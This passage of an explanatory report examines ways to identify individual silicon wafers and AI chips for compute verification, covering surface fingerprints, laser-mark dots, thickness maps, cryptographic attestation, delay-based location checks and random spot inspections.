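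Smooth metal parts are a closer comparison. Fraunhofer IPM's *Track & Trace via Fingerprint* reports a trial at a Bosch factory that makes small round parts for fuel injectors. A camera photographed a polished surface on each part, and software converted the picture into a code for later comparison. Reflections from the surface made this difficult, but the system identified 99.95% of the parts in samples of 100,000. At a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month, a 0.05% failure rate would leave 25 unidentified. That is tolerable if inspectors can examine those wafers by other means. However, the factory had no reason to test the system against forged parts.

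### Experiments on silicon

The most relevant published work comes from the solar industry. Many solar cells used to be made from multicrystalline silicon, which consists of many crystals, or grains, with visible boundaries. *Integral characterization* (Schaffarzik, Zickermann and Hummel, 2011) describes how the solar company Calisolar used the grain pattern to trace wafers. A camera photographed each wafer after sawing, and software compared the pictures to work out the wafers' original order in the block.

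The pattern survived solar cell production, though less of it was visible after each step. An acid treatment that roughens the surface caused the greatest loss. In the published example, a processed wafer still matched its own earlier picture better than the pictures of two other wafers. Schaffarzik and colleagues report that the system could match each cell to its original wafer, but they do not give an error rate.

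This method would not work on wafers for advanced chips, which are cut from a single crystal and have no grain boundaries. In *Every solar cell is an original* (Wawer, vom Bauer and colleagues), the solar company Q-Cells rejects surface recognition for single-crystal wafers because they look too uniform. It adds that even multicrystalline wafers, if they were neighbours in the same block, look so similar that a camera would need very high resolution to tell them apart. Q-Cells was promoting its own laser-marking process, but its point about single crystals is hard to dispute.

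### What might identify a chip wafer

The laser dots are probably the best feature for distinguishing two wafers with the same number, since no two dots should have exactly the same outline. The supplier would have to photograph them after the final polish, because etching and polishing change their shape. This may not work, because makers of marking equipment try to produce identical dots, and etching smooths away some of the remaining differences. No published experiment seems to have measured how reliably a camera can tell such wafers apart by their dots.

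The crystal is less helpful for identifying individual wafers. Its electrical resistance and impurities change gradually along its length, so neighbouring wafers are nearly the same in both. Measuring these properties could show that a substitute came from a different crystal, but not that somebody had swapped two neighbouring wafers.

Another possibility is a map of the wafer's thickness. Instruments that check flatness can measure thousands of points, and the small variations might form a pattern that differs from wafer to wafer. A reclaimed substitute would have a different map even if its average thickness matched. This too would need testing, because wafers polished on the same machine may have similar maps.

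Whichever feature inspectors chose, they would still need the serial number to find the one reference picture to compare with a wafer. Otherwise they would have to search the pictures of every wafer, and at one false match per million comparisons, a search through 100 million pictures would produce about 100 false matches. Sandia's particle tags include a printed code for the same reason. The tag reader uses the code to find the right reference picture, then uses the particles to check that the tag is genuine.

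A fingerprint would be useful even if it did not survive production. Substitutes for diverted wafers will usually stay in stock as blanks, so inspectors could compare them with the supplier's pictures before any film or etch had altered them. Following a wafer through production would be much harder, partly because heat could change its shape.

Testing this would not be expensive. A supplier could photograph 3,000 wafers after polishing and again after shipping. If the software recognised all of them, the true failure rate would probably be below 0.1%. The supplier could then repeat the test after common production steps, and ask an outside laboratory to make the best forgeries it could. Even a perfect fingerprint would not stop a dishonest supplier from leaving some wafers undeclared and submitting genuine pictures of only the rest.

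### Finished chips can use a secret key

A modern AI chip can prove its identity because it contains working circuits and a secret cryptographic key, which a blank wafer lacks. In a procedure called attestation, an inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against a public key from the manufacturer. The random number is different each time, so a forger cannot reuse a recording of an earlier reply. Copying the serial number on the outside of the chip does not help either, because signing requires the secret key.

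Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use serial numbers for quick screening, then confirm with attestation on a powered chip, which takes more time and equipment. They cite a 2026 American indictment to show how a visual check can fail. Prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server company Super Micro conspired to smuggle AI chips to China, using replica servers to deceive inspectors. The replicas did not work, but they had the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector who only read the stickers could have accepted the replicas, but a replica without the real chip's key could not have produced a valid signature.

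Attestation can also help show where a chip is. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. They warn that a cheat could manipulate the timing or take over a server, and that the method does not work while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse.

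A blank wafer has no power, circuits or key, and a supplier could not add them without making part of a chip on a surface that its customers want bare. Hill and colleagues thought electronic tags had great potential for arms control, but noted that they would need better data security and a reliable way to fasten them to objects. On wafers, fastening is the main obstacle. A fab could attach an electronic tag to the wafer carrier, but somebody could still swap the wafers inside.

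Attestation does not reveal which blank wafer a chip came from, either, because that link exists only in the fab's records.

Another of Avellar and Grunewald's proposals would work without any circuits. They suggest that the US government pick chips at random by serial number and require their owners to send them to a nearby embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. A verifier could similarly request blank wafers from a fab's stockroom and have a laboratory measure their thickness and examine their dots. The short deadline makes it difficult to bring a chip back from another country, but it offers little protection for wafers because a fab could polish and mark a substitute within two days. The laboratory would therefore have to be able to recognise a forgery.
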